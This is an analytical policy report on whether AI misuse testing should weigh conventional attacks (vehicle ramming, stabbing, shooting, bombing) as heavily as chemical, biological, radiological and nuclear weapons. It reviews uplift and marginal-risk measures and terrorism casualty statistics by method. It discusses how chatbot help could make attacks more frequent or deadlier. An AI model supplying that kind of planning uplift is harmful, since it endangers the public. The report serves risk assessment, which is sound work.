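# Conventional attacks and exotic weapons in assessing the harm AI could enable

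## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for misuse, meaning their use to do deliberate harm. Most discussion of how AI could enable mass killing has concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A competing view holds that vehicles, knives, guns and homemade bombs deserve at least as much weight. Such an attack kills far fewer people than an engineered disease might. But attackers use these methods far more often, so an AI system that made each attack slightly easier or deadlier could cause more deaths in total than one that slightly raised the chance of a very unlikely catastrophe.

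In September 2026, Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Washington think tank the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense. He wrote that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on keeping terrorists from building weapons of mass destruction, while terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. He concluded that the most likely violent misuse of AI is therefore help with conventional attacks. He calls the companies' work against CBRN weapons laudable and wants it to continue, but with conventional threats given about the same priority.

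Others make the same complaint but draw the line between neglected and guarded-against weapons in different places. Brian Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects small groups to use AI for relatively simple attacks, mainly with drones, and argues that raising the abilities of the least capable matters as much as extending those of the most capable. (Fishman co-founded Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI companies, and he discloses this interest.) A commentary in TIME objects that safety testing focuses too heavily on the next pandemic, and it counts chemical weapons as neglected, along with explosives. Brobst counts nerve agents among the weapons the companies already guard against, so evidence that they neglect one of these groups of weapons is not necessarily evidence that they neglect another.

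### What the words mean

In this report, a *conventional attack* is one that uses a vehicle, a blade, a firearm, fire or an ordinary explosive. An *exotic weapon* is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one. These definitions sort attacks by method, regardless of size. Brobst points out that bombs have often killed more people than the worst chemical terrorist attack, and that no terrorist has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear one. Other sources don't always define terms the same way. ProtectUK, a British police site, includes damage to infrastructure as well as injury under "vehicle as a weapon", whereas *vehicle ramming* here covers only driving into people.

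*Uplift* is what an AI system adds to what a person could have done without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. A person who follows wrong AI advice can end up worse off than one who never asked. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the concept as poorly defined and therefore hard to measure.

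In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing how well people do a task with AI by how well they do it without. The people without AI still get search engines, documentation and other common tools, since a real attacker would have them. A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing. If nobody could do the task without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the most serious kind of warning.

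The ratio works well for exotic weapons, which almost nobody can make, but poorly for conventional attacks. If half of all attempts at a simple attack already succeed, even perfect AI help could only double the success rate, so the ratio for success can never exceed 2. Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be built to detect. A study designed around that figure would have no chance of flagging the simple attack, however many people attempted it.

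Uplift concerns one person's ability, whereas *marginal risk* is the extra risk an AI system creates in the world beyond what existing tools already pose. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around marginal risk for models that anyone can download, and compared them with closed models and with older technology such as web search. Marginal risk depends partly on how many people want to use the uplift, so a small uplift spread over many willing attackers can create more of it than a large uplift that nobody wants to use.

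### Expected harm, with AI and without

The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Brobst's headline claim is about which kind of attack is more likely, but whether conventional attacks matter as much as exotic ones also depends on how severe the harm from each would be.

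The usual way to combine the two is to multiply. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write it for terrorism as

**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

where the attempt rate is how often people try, the success rate is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. "Expected" means the average over a long run of years, so a weapon that kills nobody in most decades can still carry a high expected harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the first factor further, into the number of people who might attack and the number of attempts each makes. They also insist on estimating the risk without AI first, as a reference point.

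That reference point gives AI's share of the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute the product once with AI and once without, and subtract:

**AI's share = (attempts × success rate × severity, with AI) − (attempts × success rate × severity, without AI)**

They do this for each route to harm and add up the results. Their paper covers cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they found too little evidence to give a numerical estimate for biological weapons. The same calculation applies to attacks with a knife or a car.

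Here is an example with invented numbers, chosen to be easy to multiply and not to resemble any real country.

| | Attempts a year | Success rate | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, without AI | 100 | 50% | 4 | 200 |
| Conventional, with AI | 110 | 60% | 4 | 264 |
| Exotic, without AI | 0.1 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Exotic, with AI | 0.2 | 2% | 10,000 | 40 |

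In this world AI adds 64 deaths a year through conventional attacks and 30 through exotic ones. The extra conventional attempts alone would have added 20 deaths, and the better success rate alone would have added 40. The other 4 occur because the additional attackers also succeed more often. AI doubled both the attempts and the success rate for the exotic weapon but raised them only slightly for the conventional attack. It still adds more deaths through conventional attacks because they were already killing far more people.

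### The five premises

Brobst does not number the steps of his argument in his opinion piece, but the full case for giving conventional attacks at least equal weight requires five.

1. Most attacks that kill many people use simple methods.
2. Attackers will go on preferring those methods when AI is available to them.
3. Only the difference AI makes counts as AI-enabled harm.
4. AI lowers a barrier that now holds such attacks back.
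5. Many small increases add up to more than a rare large one.

The first premise is about past attacks. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), published by the think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian report that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The figure gives the premise some support, but it includes attacks that killed nobody and leaves out killers with no political aim. Testing the premise requires a count of attacks with many victims.

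Premise 2 extends the historical record to the future, and it could be false even if premise 1 is true. If attackers use simple methods only because the alternatives are too hard, then an AI system that made the alternatives easier would change the mix of methods they use, and a century of data on knives and guns would be a poor guide to the next ten years.

A *barrier*, in premise 4, is anything that stops a would-be attacker from attempting or completing an attack, such as a lack of knowledge, materials or resolve. Writers who think AI lowers barriers make three different predictions about the effect, and evidence for one does little to support the others. Brobst compares pairs of past attacks with very different death tolls and attributes the difference largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, which is mostly an argument about severity. Byman and Subrahmanian expect low-level attackers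 to become modestly more competent, which would affect the success rate first, but they also think stress, inexperience and poor logistics will still cause many plots to fail. Kempkey and colleagues, writing about catastrophic terrorism, judge that AI help with planning will probably increase attempts and successes. They are less sure about severity because attackers must still do the physical work, and they say their judgements concern the direction of each change, not its size.

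Premise 4 is also in tension with the first two. Simple methods are popular largely because they take so little skill, which leaves little for an adviser to add. Driving a car into a crowd has hardly any knowledge barrier for AI to lower, while a homemade bomb has more of one. The argument may therefore hold for some conventional attacks and fail for others. A defender can't support it by combining the frequency of the easiest methods with the difficulty of the hardest ones, because those are different attacks.

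The invented table shows how heavily premise 5 depends on a single guess, the death toll of a successful exotic attack. If that toll rises from 10,000 to 100,000 and nothing else changes, AI's share for exotic weapons grows from 30 deaths a year to 300, nearly five times the conventional 64. Nobody has good data on the toll. Byman and Subrahmanian think the ordinary effects of AI on terrorism will matter most in the near term, but they still hold that small probabilities of catastrophe justify sustained vigilance.

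### Why only the difference counts

Premise 3 is a rule about how to count harm, and it can look like an excuse. One could object that if a killer used a chatbot to plan an attack, the chatbot was part of the attack, and it is no defence that the killer might have found the same material in a library.

This may well be right as a point about blame. A company can owe the public an explanation for what its product told a murderer even if the murder would have happened anyway, much as a shopkeeper who knowingly sells a murderer a knife isn't excused because another shop would have sold one. But the question here is how much harm AI adds, and a count of attacks that involved AI doesn't measure that. As more people use chatbots for everything, more attackers will use them too, whether or not the chatbots make any difference. For the same reason, nearly all killings would now count as "involving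 a phone".

In the invented example, suppose 80 of the 110 conventional attackers with access to AI consulted it, and that they succeeded at the average rate of 60 percent. They would have killed 192 people. AI's share of the harm, the number of people who would be alive without it, was 64, so attributing all 192 deaths to AI overstates its share threefold.

Counts of attacks in which someone used AI are still informative. AI advice cannot have worsened an attack in which nobody used AI, so a complete count would set an upper limit on the harm done by that route. In practice the count is incomplete and hard to interpret. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes a case in which Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August who was suspected of planning a school attack, and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the possible planning.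 If the allegation is true, the teenager used AI, but we still don't know what the teenager would have done without it.

Premise 3 also excuses AI companies less than it may seem to, because the difference AI makes includes cases where someone could have found the information elsewhere but would have given up looking. Brobst relies on this when he argues that easier access to information makes its use more likely, even when the information was already public. His argument therefore depends on premise 3. The same rule has to apply to exotic weapons. A comparison would be biased if it counted every chatbot conversation before a stabbing but only the proven contribution to a bioweapon.

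A better objection concerns what "without AI" means. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use, including the state of the world in some earlier year, a company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Using a competitor's model is dangerous because, if each company measures only what its new model adds to what its rivals already sell, every step can look negligible while the total risk grows. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month, which makes 10 percent in total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the comparison with web search useful but warns of the same problem when developers compare a new model with every other model on the market.

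This is a good reason to choose the baseline carefully, but not to abandon it. Premise 3 should compare a world with AI systems to a world without them, in which attackers can still use search engines and manuals and help each other. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline. It counts what all the models have jointly added, so no company can dismiss its own contribution by pointing to other companies' models.

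### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Any one premise can be false while the others hold, and the consequences depend on which one it is. If premise 4 is false, AI accounts for almost none of the harm from conventional attacks, however many people they kill, so the record behind premise 1 is irrelevant to the argument. If only premise 5 is false, AI does make conventional attacks worse, but exotic weapons still deserve first place.

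All five premises have to hold for the strong conclusion, that AI's effect on conventional attacks matters more than its effect on exotic weapons. The weaker conclusion, that conventional attacks deserve more attention than they get, does not require premise 5. It requires premise 3, some version of premise 4, and enough future conventional attacks for a small change to cause deaths, even if they no longer make up the majority. It also requires two claims missing from the five premises, that present attention falls short of what the added harm warrants and that more of it would do some good. Fishman's position is close to the weaker conclusion. He says that empowering terrorists is not the most profound risk from AI, and that it should get more attention than it does. Brobst, who asks for a similar level of importance, is somewhere between the two conclusions. His position requires conventional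 attacks to matter nearly as much as exotic weapons, so he has to address the size of the rare catastrophe as well as the frequency of the common attack.

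## Which methods kill most people in attacks on the public

People who call simple methods the main threat may mean that attackers use them most often, that they have killed the most people in total, or that they kill the most people per attack. In worldwide records, bombs and guns are the most frequently used weapons and have killed the most people in total. Ranking methods by deaths per attack is much harder, because a few massacres can move a method from the bottom of the list to the top.

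### Europe and the United States in 2025

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* lists 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025. Attackers completed 22, 3 failed, and the authorities foiled 20. For the United States, *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Zoschak and Keneally, 2026), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, counts 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots. It covers killers from violent online subcultures as well as political terrorists.

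| Method | EU, 45 attacks | US, 74 attacks and plots |
|---|---|---|
| Blade | 15 | 9 |
| Explosives | 11 | 17 |
| Fire | 7 | 9 |
| Firearm | 5 | 51 |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 | 6 |

The European column gives each attack a single method. It omits two cases of property damage and four attacks for which Europol states no method. The American column counts every type of weapon in an incident. About a fifth of the incidents involved more than one type, so the column adds up to more than 74. Neither column lists an exotic weapon.

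Stabbing was the most common method in Europe, while guns featured in 69 percent of the American incidents. The European ranking changes from year to year. In 2024 arson came first, with 22 of 58 attacks, according to eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, a summary of the previous year's report. Much of that arson was not meant to kill. Left-wing and anarchist attackers carried out 12 of the 45 attacks in 2025, mostly against buildings and vehicles, and hurt nobody. A count of attacks by method therefore combines attempts to kill people with attempts to damage property.

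The 22 completed European attacks killed six people. Five of them died in the nine jihadist attacks, which comprised eight stabbings and one car ramming. The ramming, in Munich in February, killed two people, and the stabbings killed three. Europol also attributes 57 of the 81 injuries in jihadist attacks to Munich. Ramming was one of the rarest methods in the EU that year but caused a third of the deaths. The totals are too small for that share to be a reliable guide to other years.

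Something similar happened in the United States, where Zoschak and Keneally counted 50 deaths, about four times as many as in 2024. Fourteen of the victims, or 28 percent, died on New Year's Day in New Orleans, when a man drove a truck into a crowd. Ramming featured in only 8 percent of the year's incidents.

### Bombs, guns and blades worldwide

Bombs and guns caused 67 percent of the 339,435 deaths in the terrorist attacks analysed by Tin, Margus and Ciottone (2021). Their paper, *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks*, covers 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019. The data come from the Global Terrorism Database, the longest worldwide series, which researchers at the University of Maryland maintain from news reports and other public sources. Attackers used explosives in 49 percent of the attacks and firearms in 27 percent. The combined share of about three quarters is close to the figure of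 over 80 percent that Byman and Subrahmanian give for the last decade.

A second study of the same database lets us divide those deaths between bombs and guns. Alruqi (2026), in *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, found that firearm attacks killed 1.76 people for each person they wounded, while explosive attacks killed 0.38. Tin and colleagues' percentages imply that bombs and guns together killed about 228,000 people and wounded about 394,000. The only split that fits both the totals and the ratios is roughly 128,000 deaths from explosives and 100,000 from firearms. This is an estimate, since the two studies cover slightly different years and treat missing figures differently. But bombs would still rank first if the estimate were somewhat off, because all weapons other than bombs and guns, including unidentified ones, killed about 112,000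 people.

Alruqi also counted attacks with knives, machetes, axes and other blades, and the database can be searched for attacks in which the weapon was a vehicle. That gives four methods to compare.

| Method | Attacks | Deaths | Average deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | about 82,000 | about 128,000 | 1.6 |
| Firearms | about 45,000 | about 100,000 | 2.2 |
| Blades | 2,616 | 10,695 | 4.1 |
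| Vehicles | 257 | 808 | 3.1 |

The vehicle row leaves out the attacks of September 11, 2001. The database classifies the hijacked airliners as vehicles, and including them would raise the average for vehicles from about 3 deaths to about 14.

Blade attacks killed nearly twice as many people on average as gun attacks, yet the typical blade attack in Alruqi's data had one victim, counting the dead and wounded together. A small number of massacres raise the average, many of them committed by armed groups during civil conflicts. The largest, at Mai Kadra in Ethiopia in 2020, killed 766 people. Without Algeria and sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the worst massacres took place, the average falls to about 1.6 deaths per attack. The 109 attacks by people acting alone killed 113 people, or about one per attack.

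So there is no single answer to which method is deadliest per attack. The average of 4.1 deaths is the right figure for the expected harm of all blade attacks, because the total should include the massacres, but it is about four times too high for the harm a lone person with a knife is likely to do. Arguments about AI and terrorism mostly concern people acting alone or in small groups, who have nobody experienced to ask, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one.

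The same caution applies to the newest global totals. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a different database, counts 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025. That is the lowest death toll since its series began in 2007 and about half the 2015 peak of 10,882. The 20 deadliest attacks, which the index describes individually, made up less than 1 percent of all attacks but killed 1,284 people, 23 percent of the year's deaths.

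All 20 attacks were conventional. Gunmen carried out most of them, three were massacres with blades, and one began with a car bomb. None was a vehicle ramming. This is the most direct evidence for premise 1 because it concerns attacks that killed many people, not attacks in general.

These 20 attacks are weaker evidence for the argument about AI. All took place in sub-Saharan Africa, and the index attributes each to an established armed group such as Islamic State. At least half involved attacks on soldiers or military positions. The methods were conventional, but storming an army base is not simple, and the people who do it have commanders, training and captured weapons. Only about 1 percent of the year's terrorism deaths occurred outside countries in conflict.

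The Institute for Economics & Peace counts 57 terrorism deaths in Western countries in 2025, up from 15 the year before but far below the peak of 194 in 2016. The shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, which killed 15 people, and the attack in New Orleans caused about half of the 2025 deaths. The baseline for estimating the harm chatbots could do by helping isolated attackers in rich countries is therefore dozens of terrorism deaths a year, not the thousands in the global total.

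### Vehicle ramming

The Mineta Transportation Institute, a research centre at San José State University, keeps the most detailed record of vehicle rammings, covering attacks on the public whatever the driver's motive. In *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, Jenkins and Butterworth (2025) counted 27 attacks and 76 deaths worldwide from November 2024 to July 2025.

By their count, slightly more than half of those deaths occurred in one attack in November 2024 in Zhuhai, in the Chinese province of Guangdong, where a man angry about his divorce settlement drove into a group of people exercising. Chinese police announced 35 deaths at the time, which would be slightly under half. The New Orleans attack killed 14 people, an attack on a street festival in Vancouver killed 11, and one on the Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, killed six. On either figure for Zhuhai, these four attacks account for about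 nine in ten of the deaths. The other 23 attacks killed at most ten people in total.

The pattern is similar over a longer period. Jenkins and Butterworth count 270 ramming attacks from 2013 to July 2025, which killed 480 people, an average of 1.8 per attack. The attack in Nice in July 2016 killed 86 people, 18 percent of the total, and Nice and Zhuhai together account for about a quarter of the deaths. France has the second-highest death toll of any country, after China, but its 11 other attacks killed two people in total. The United States had the most attacks, 85, with 56 deaths, while Israel and the Palestinian territories had 70 attacks and 27 deaths.

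Jenkins and Butterworth find that deaths from ramming attacks in richer countries fell over the period, but rose slightly if two unusually deadly attacks are left out. They define richer countries as the members of the OECD except Turkey, Colombia and Israel. These countries had 156 attacks and 251 deaths. The two attacks, in Nice and at a Berlin Christmas market later in 2016, caused 98 of the deaths. Without them, the average falls from 1.6 deaths per attack to about 1.

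Jenkins and Butterworth leave the deadliest vehicle attacks out of the trend lines as statistical outliers. That is reasonable for describing a typical year, but an estimate of expected harm should include them because it has to average over the bad years too. They warn that an attack on the scale of Nice could happen again. An estimate that counts rare catastrophes caused by viruses should also count those caused by trucks.

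The number of attacks is a steadier measure than the number of deaths. It has risen slightly in the richer countries as a group and more clearly in the United States. Across the group, the increase comes from attacks with no ideological motive, while ideological attacks have stayed flat. Jenkins and Butterworth find that vehicle rammings come in clusters, as if one inspires the next, but they see no sustained rise like that in airline hijackings around 1970.

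The Global Terrorism Database, which counts only attacks with a political, religious, economic or social aim, shows a sharper rise in vehicle attacks, followed by a fall. Of the 257 it records between 1970 and 2019, 183 took place from 2014 onward. The count peaked at 45 in 2015 and was down to 21 in 2019. Part of that peak came from one conflict. *When a vehicle becomes a weapon*, a medical study from Israel, reports a surge of such attacks there from September 2015.

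Ramming is not the most common method in any of these records. It accounted for 1 of 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, 6 of 74 incidents in the United States, and about 0.15 percent of terrorist attacks worldwide over 50 years. Among them, it caused the most deaths only in Western countries in 2016, when the ramming attacks in Nice and Berlin killed 98 of the 194 people who died from terrorism there.

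Which method kills the most people per attack depends on the dataset. In the terrorism database, vehicle attacks kill an average of 3.1 people, more than attacks with guns or bombs. In the Mineta record, which includes drivers with no political or ideological motive, the average is 1.8, below the 2.2 for terrorist attacks with guns. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different kinds of attacker, but it gives little reason to single out vehicles as unusually deadly.

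Ramming is better understood as one kind of attack by people acting alone with something they already own or can easily get. In Europe, these attackers mostly use knives. Lone attackers completed 12 attacks in the EU in 2025, and Europol reports that nine used a blade, one a vehicle, one a gun and one an incendiary device. In the United States, lone attackers mostly use guns.

Premise 5 depends on many small increases adding up, so it matters how many people each type of attack already kills. Vehicle ramming killed about 38 people a year worldwide between 2013 and mid-2025. If AI made such attacks 10 percent deadlier overall, about four more people would die each year. An argument that conventional attacks rival a catastrophe therefore has to include guns and bombs, which have killed far more people.

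### The toll of exotic weapons

Exotic weapons account for 0.2 percent of the attacks that Tin and colleagues analysed, or about 340 attacks in 50 years. That is probably more than the number of terrorist attacks with vehicles over the same period, which was 257. Vehicle ramming became the more familiar threat only in the last decade.

The best-known exotic attack took place in 1995, when members of the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Published death tolls range from 12 to 14 because officials attributed some deaths to the attack only years later. According to *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*, it injured about 5,500 people, more than 60 percent of everyone wounded in terrorist attacks in East Asia over those five decades. The region's deadliest attack, in the Chinese city of Urumqi in 2009, killed 184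 people. Alruqi lists it among the attacks with blades.

The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, by the FBI's count. Neither the letters nor the Tokyo attack killed more people than the shooting at Bondi Beach.

Death counts alone understate the harm exotic weapons have done. Chemical attacks injured about 50 people each on average and biological attacks about 29, compared with about 3 for terrorist attacks of all kinds. Like the figures for ramming, these averages depend on outliers. If all 340 or so exotic attacks had been chemical, the Tokyo attack alone would account for nearly a third of the people injured in chemical attacks, and its real share must be larger because some of the 340 were not chemical.

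No attack in this record comes close to the 10,000 deaths in the invented example of an exotic attack. The record therefore supports the view that terrorists have so far killed few people with exotic weapons. It can't show how many people a successful attack with an engineered disease would kill, because nobody has carried one out. Estimating a harm outside the record is a problem in the statistics of extreme events.

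### What the counts leave out

The largest gap in the data comes from leaving out attacks because of their motive. Europol counts only what EU governments classify as terrorism, and it reports five deaths from completed attacks in 2024. The Magdeburg attack killed six people that December, so it can't be in the count. The EU figures for 2025 include one ramming, in Munich, but not the one in Mannheim three weeks later, in which a driver killed two people. Including Mannheim would have doubled both the number of ramming attacks and the number of deaths from them.

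A dataset restricted to terrorism would miss most vehicle ramming attacks and, outside the richer countries, most of the deaths they cause. Jenkins and Butterworth found that in the richer countries, 77 percent of the attackers since 1964 had an unknown motive or appeared mentally disturbed, and those attackers caused 37 percent of the deaths. In the rest of the world, excluding Israel and the Palestinian territories, such people made up 82 percent of attackers and caused 75 percent of the deaths.

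Their own record excludes drivers who aimed at people they knew, at soldiers or officials, or at other vehicles. It also excludes the rammings at Black Lives Matter protests in 2020, most of which they judged to be attempts to intimidate.

Zoschak and Keneally count a wider range of attacks than most terrorism researchers but exclude those they attribute entirely to mental illness, such as the stabbing of 11 people at a Walmart in Michigan in July 2025. They also exclude killings over personal disputes, unplanned violence and between 100 and 500 school threats they knew too little about. Definitions make a large difference even for the same country and year. For the United States in 2025, Zoschak and Keneally count 39 completed attacks and 50 deaths, while the Institute for Economics & Peace counts 13 attacks and 28 deaths.

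Attacks with more than one weapon are also hard to classify. In October 2025 a man drove into pedestrians outside a synagogue in Manchester and then stabbed worshippers, killing two people according to the index. A dataset that records one main weapon per attack has to classify this as either a ramming or a stabbing. Alruqi counted only attacks in which a blade was the main weapon, whereas Zoschak and Keneally record every type of weapon used. Their method describes the attacks more fully but makes it harder to assign deaths to a particular weapon.

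The data are also less certain for older and poorly documented attacks. The Global Terrorism Database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably misses attacks in places with few reporters. Four organisations have collected its data in turn, and Alruqi notes that an apparent surge in blade attacks ended in 1997, when the first organisation handed over to the second. The database's casualty figures can include the attackers. Injury counts vary even for recent, well-reported attacks. Europol gives 57 injured for Munich, while Jenkins and Butterworth give 37, including the two who later died.

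Most of these gaps make premise 1 look weaker than it is. The excluded attacks that Zoschak and Keneally describe are shootings, stabbings and arson, and every missing ramming is conventional by definition, so fuller data would probably raise the conventional share. Tin and colleagues' data make the premise look stronger by excluding attacks by states, including any use of chemical weapons by governments, but those attacks are weak evidence of what a private person could do.

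A harder problem is that all these datasets record only what people did or were caught planning. The count of exotic attacks would be low if hardly anyone wanted such weapons, but also if many people wanted them and gave up early because they didn't know how to get them.

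## Why attackers choose simple methods

Premise 2 is that attackers will keep preferring simple methods when AI is available to them. Whether they will depends partly on why exotic attacks are rare. If hardly anyone wants an exotic weapon, help with making one changes little, but if people now give up because they lack the ability, that help could lead them to carry on.

Real attackers hardly ever choose exotic weapons. In the invented example, an attempt with the exotic weapon had a 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, or 100 deaths on average, while a conventional attempt averaged two. An attacker who cared only about the average would pick the exotic weapon. Either the real odds are much worse than in the example or attackers care about something besides the average death toll, and probably both are true.

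### What makes a weapon attractive

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman proposed nine properties that attract terrorists to a weapon. Their initials spell MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable (meaning portable), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for the user. In *Policing Terrorism* (2008), a guide for police chiefs published by the US Justice Department's COPS Office, they call availability perhaps the most important property. They argue that weapons of mass destruction meet few of the criteria because they are hard to get, complicated, unpredictable and liable to harm the attackers and their sympathisers.

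Attackers may not use a weapon even when it is available. Clarke and Newman cite an estimate that manufacturers had produced 700,000 portable anti-aircraft missiles since the 1970s. Terrorists could buy them fairly easily on the black market, and many groups hostile to the United States probably had some, yet none seemed to have fired one at an American airliner.

Violent groups adopt new technologies that are cheap, simple, portable, easy to hide and on sale to the public, according to the terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose account is summarised by Broekaert and the terrorism researcher Colin Clarke in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026). The list overlaps heavily with MURDEROUS, but Cronin draws a different lesson from it. Her *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* contrasts technologies that governments could keep to themselves, such as nuclear weapons, with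 those that spread through ordinary commerce, such as dynamite in the nineteenth century and digital devices now. Attackers may want the same properties in every period, but the weapons that have those properties change. Cronin found that terrorist innovation over the previous twenty years was a poor guide to the future.

A third approach uses the concept of *affordance*, which the psychologist James J. Gibson developed to describe what an environment lets an animal do. A tool's affordances depend on both its design and its user. Anyone who can drive can use a car for ramming, but someone with no training can do very little with a laboratory. On this analysis, terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, and much slower to adopt new weapons. We should therefore expect AI to change their propaganda before it changes their attacks.

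People can also believe a tool lets them do something it doesn't, which affordance theorists call a false affordance. If a chatbot wrongly convinced someone that a biological weapon was within reach, that person might spend months on a project that fails instead of committing a stabbing. Deaths could then fall even as more people attempted exotic attacks.

Clarke and Newman admit that they made their list "by trying to think like terrorists", and nobody has validated either their list or Cronin's against data. Neither list weights its factors, so both can explain almost any choice after the fact. Clarke and Newman note that many members of the Provisional Irish Republican Army died when their own bombs exploded early. Bombs are still the most common terrorist weapon worldwide, so their destructiveness must often outweigh the danger to the user, but we can't use the list to predict when. We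 also can't use it to predict what attackers would do if AI made exotic weapons less complicated but left them just as unpredictable.

### Failure, supporters and imitation

Byman and Subrahmanian, in their brief for CSIS, argue that attackers prefer familiar weapons mainly because failure can harm the group. A botched operation can expose a network, deprive it of a safe haven and provoke retaliation. Even a new bomb that merely fails to explode embarrasses the group and wastes scarce money and time. Testing would make failure less likely, but it would also give the authorities more chances to notice. Existing methods also work well enough. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, cites an estimate that the 1993 World Trade Center bomb cost $400 and did $550 million of damage.

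The risk of failure partly explains why attackers don't choose the weapon with the highest average toll. A 1 percent chance of enormous success can produce a high average, but a group that can make only one or two attempts will almost certainly fail. Even after 50 attempts, there is about a 60 percent chance that none will have succeeded. A group that has to survive its failures therefore has good reason to prefer a weapon that usually works. It would have less reason if AI advice made failures rarer or testing less necessary.

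Most groups also have supporters to lose. Even Islamic State has constituents, as Byman and Subrahmanian point out, and wouldn't want large numbers of them to suffer. Other groups have aims that mass killing wouldn't serve. Clarke and Newman mention environmental extremists, who choose narrow targets, and hostage-takers, who want concessions. AI can't overcome this reluctance by making a weapon more likely to work, because a group that would regard an epidemic among its own people as a disaster has no use for a more reliable way of starting one.

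Attackers' restraint is strongest for contagious diseases, which nobody can confine to the enemy. It is weaker for chemical weapons, which, like bombs, mostly harm people nearby. It also varies between groups. Sandler argues that religious terrorists often treat a whole population as the enemy and don't try to win over outsiders. He reports that after the Cold War, the likelihood that an international terrorist incident would kill or injure someone rose by 17 percentage points.

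Attackers also copy each other. Sandler observes that news coverage lets groups adopt one another's innovations without having to develop them. Hijackings became more frequent after several had occurred close together, but only if the earlier ones had succeeded. Even the attacks of September 11, 2001 had forerunners. Hijackers had planned to crash an airliner into an Israeli city in 1986 and another into Paris in 1994, but commandos stormed both planes on the ground.

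Imitation keeps attackers using simple methods only while exotic attacks keep failing or killing few people. One well-publicised success with an exotic weapon could give later attackers a model to copy, as earlier hijackings did.

### What happened when a method became harder

The best-studied case of attackers changing methods began in January 1973, when American airports started screening passengers with metal detectors. Airports elsewhere soon followed. Before screening began, hijackings had averaged more than 16 a quarter worldwide.

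*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, to test whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. Analysing all the methods together matters because a study of hijackings alone would count every prevented hijacking as a success, even if the hijackers had turned to kidnapping.

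Many terrorist groups apparently switched to other kinds of attack after airports installed metal detectors. By Sandler's account, the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that didn't involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) add that the groups switched mainly to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Stronger security at American embassies had a similar effect. From October 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but more diplomats and soldiers were assassinated away from the guarded buildings.

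A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, summarised in the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions database, pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7. The combined effect on the number of attacks was not statistically significant. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the five are not fully independent. Something other than airport security may also have increased kidnappings in the 1970s.

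Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe a new wave of hijackings between 1978 and 1981, after the hijackers who persisted had found weapons and threats that the detectors couldn't catch.

These results cast doubt on premise 2 because they suggest that attackers switch methods depending on how hard each one is compared with the alternatives. If making hijacking harder drove people away from it, making exotic weapons easier might draw people towards them.

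When hijacking became harder, many groups moved to similar types of attack. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes this shift, drawing on Enders's research. Kidnappings, like hijackings, offer ransoms, prisoner releases and publicity. This evidence suggests that making exotic weapons easier to obtain would mostly attract people who already want the effects of such weapons. But it comes from international terrorism, much of it the work of organised groups with demands, so it is a weak guide to how someone would act alone if they wanted nothing from the authorities.

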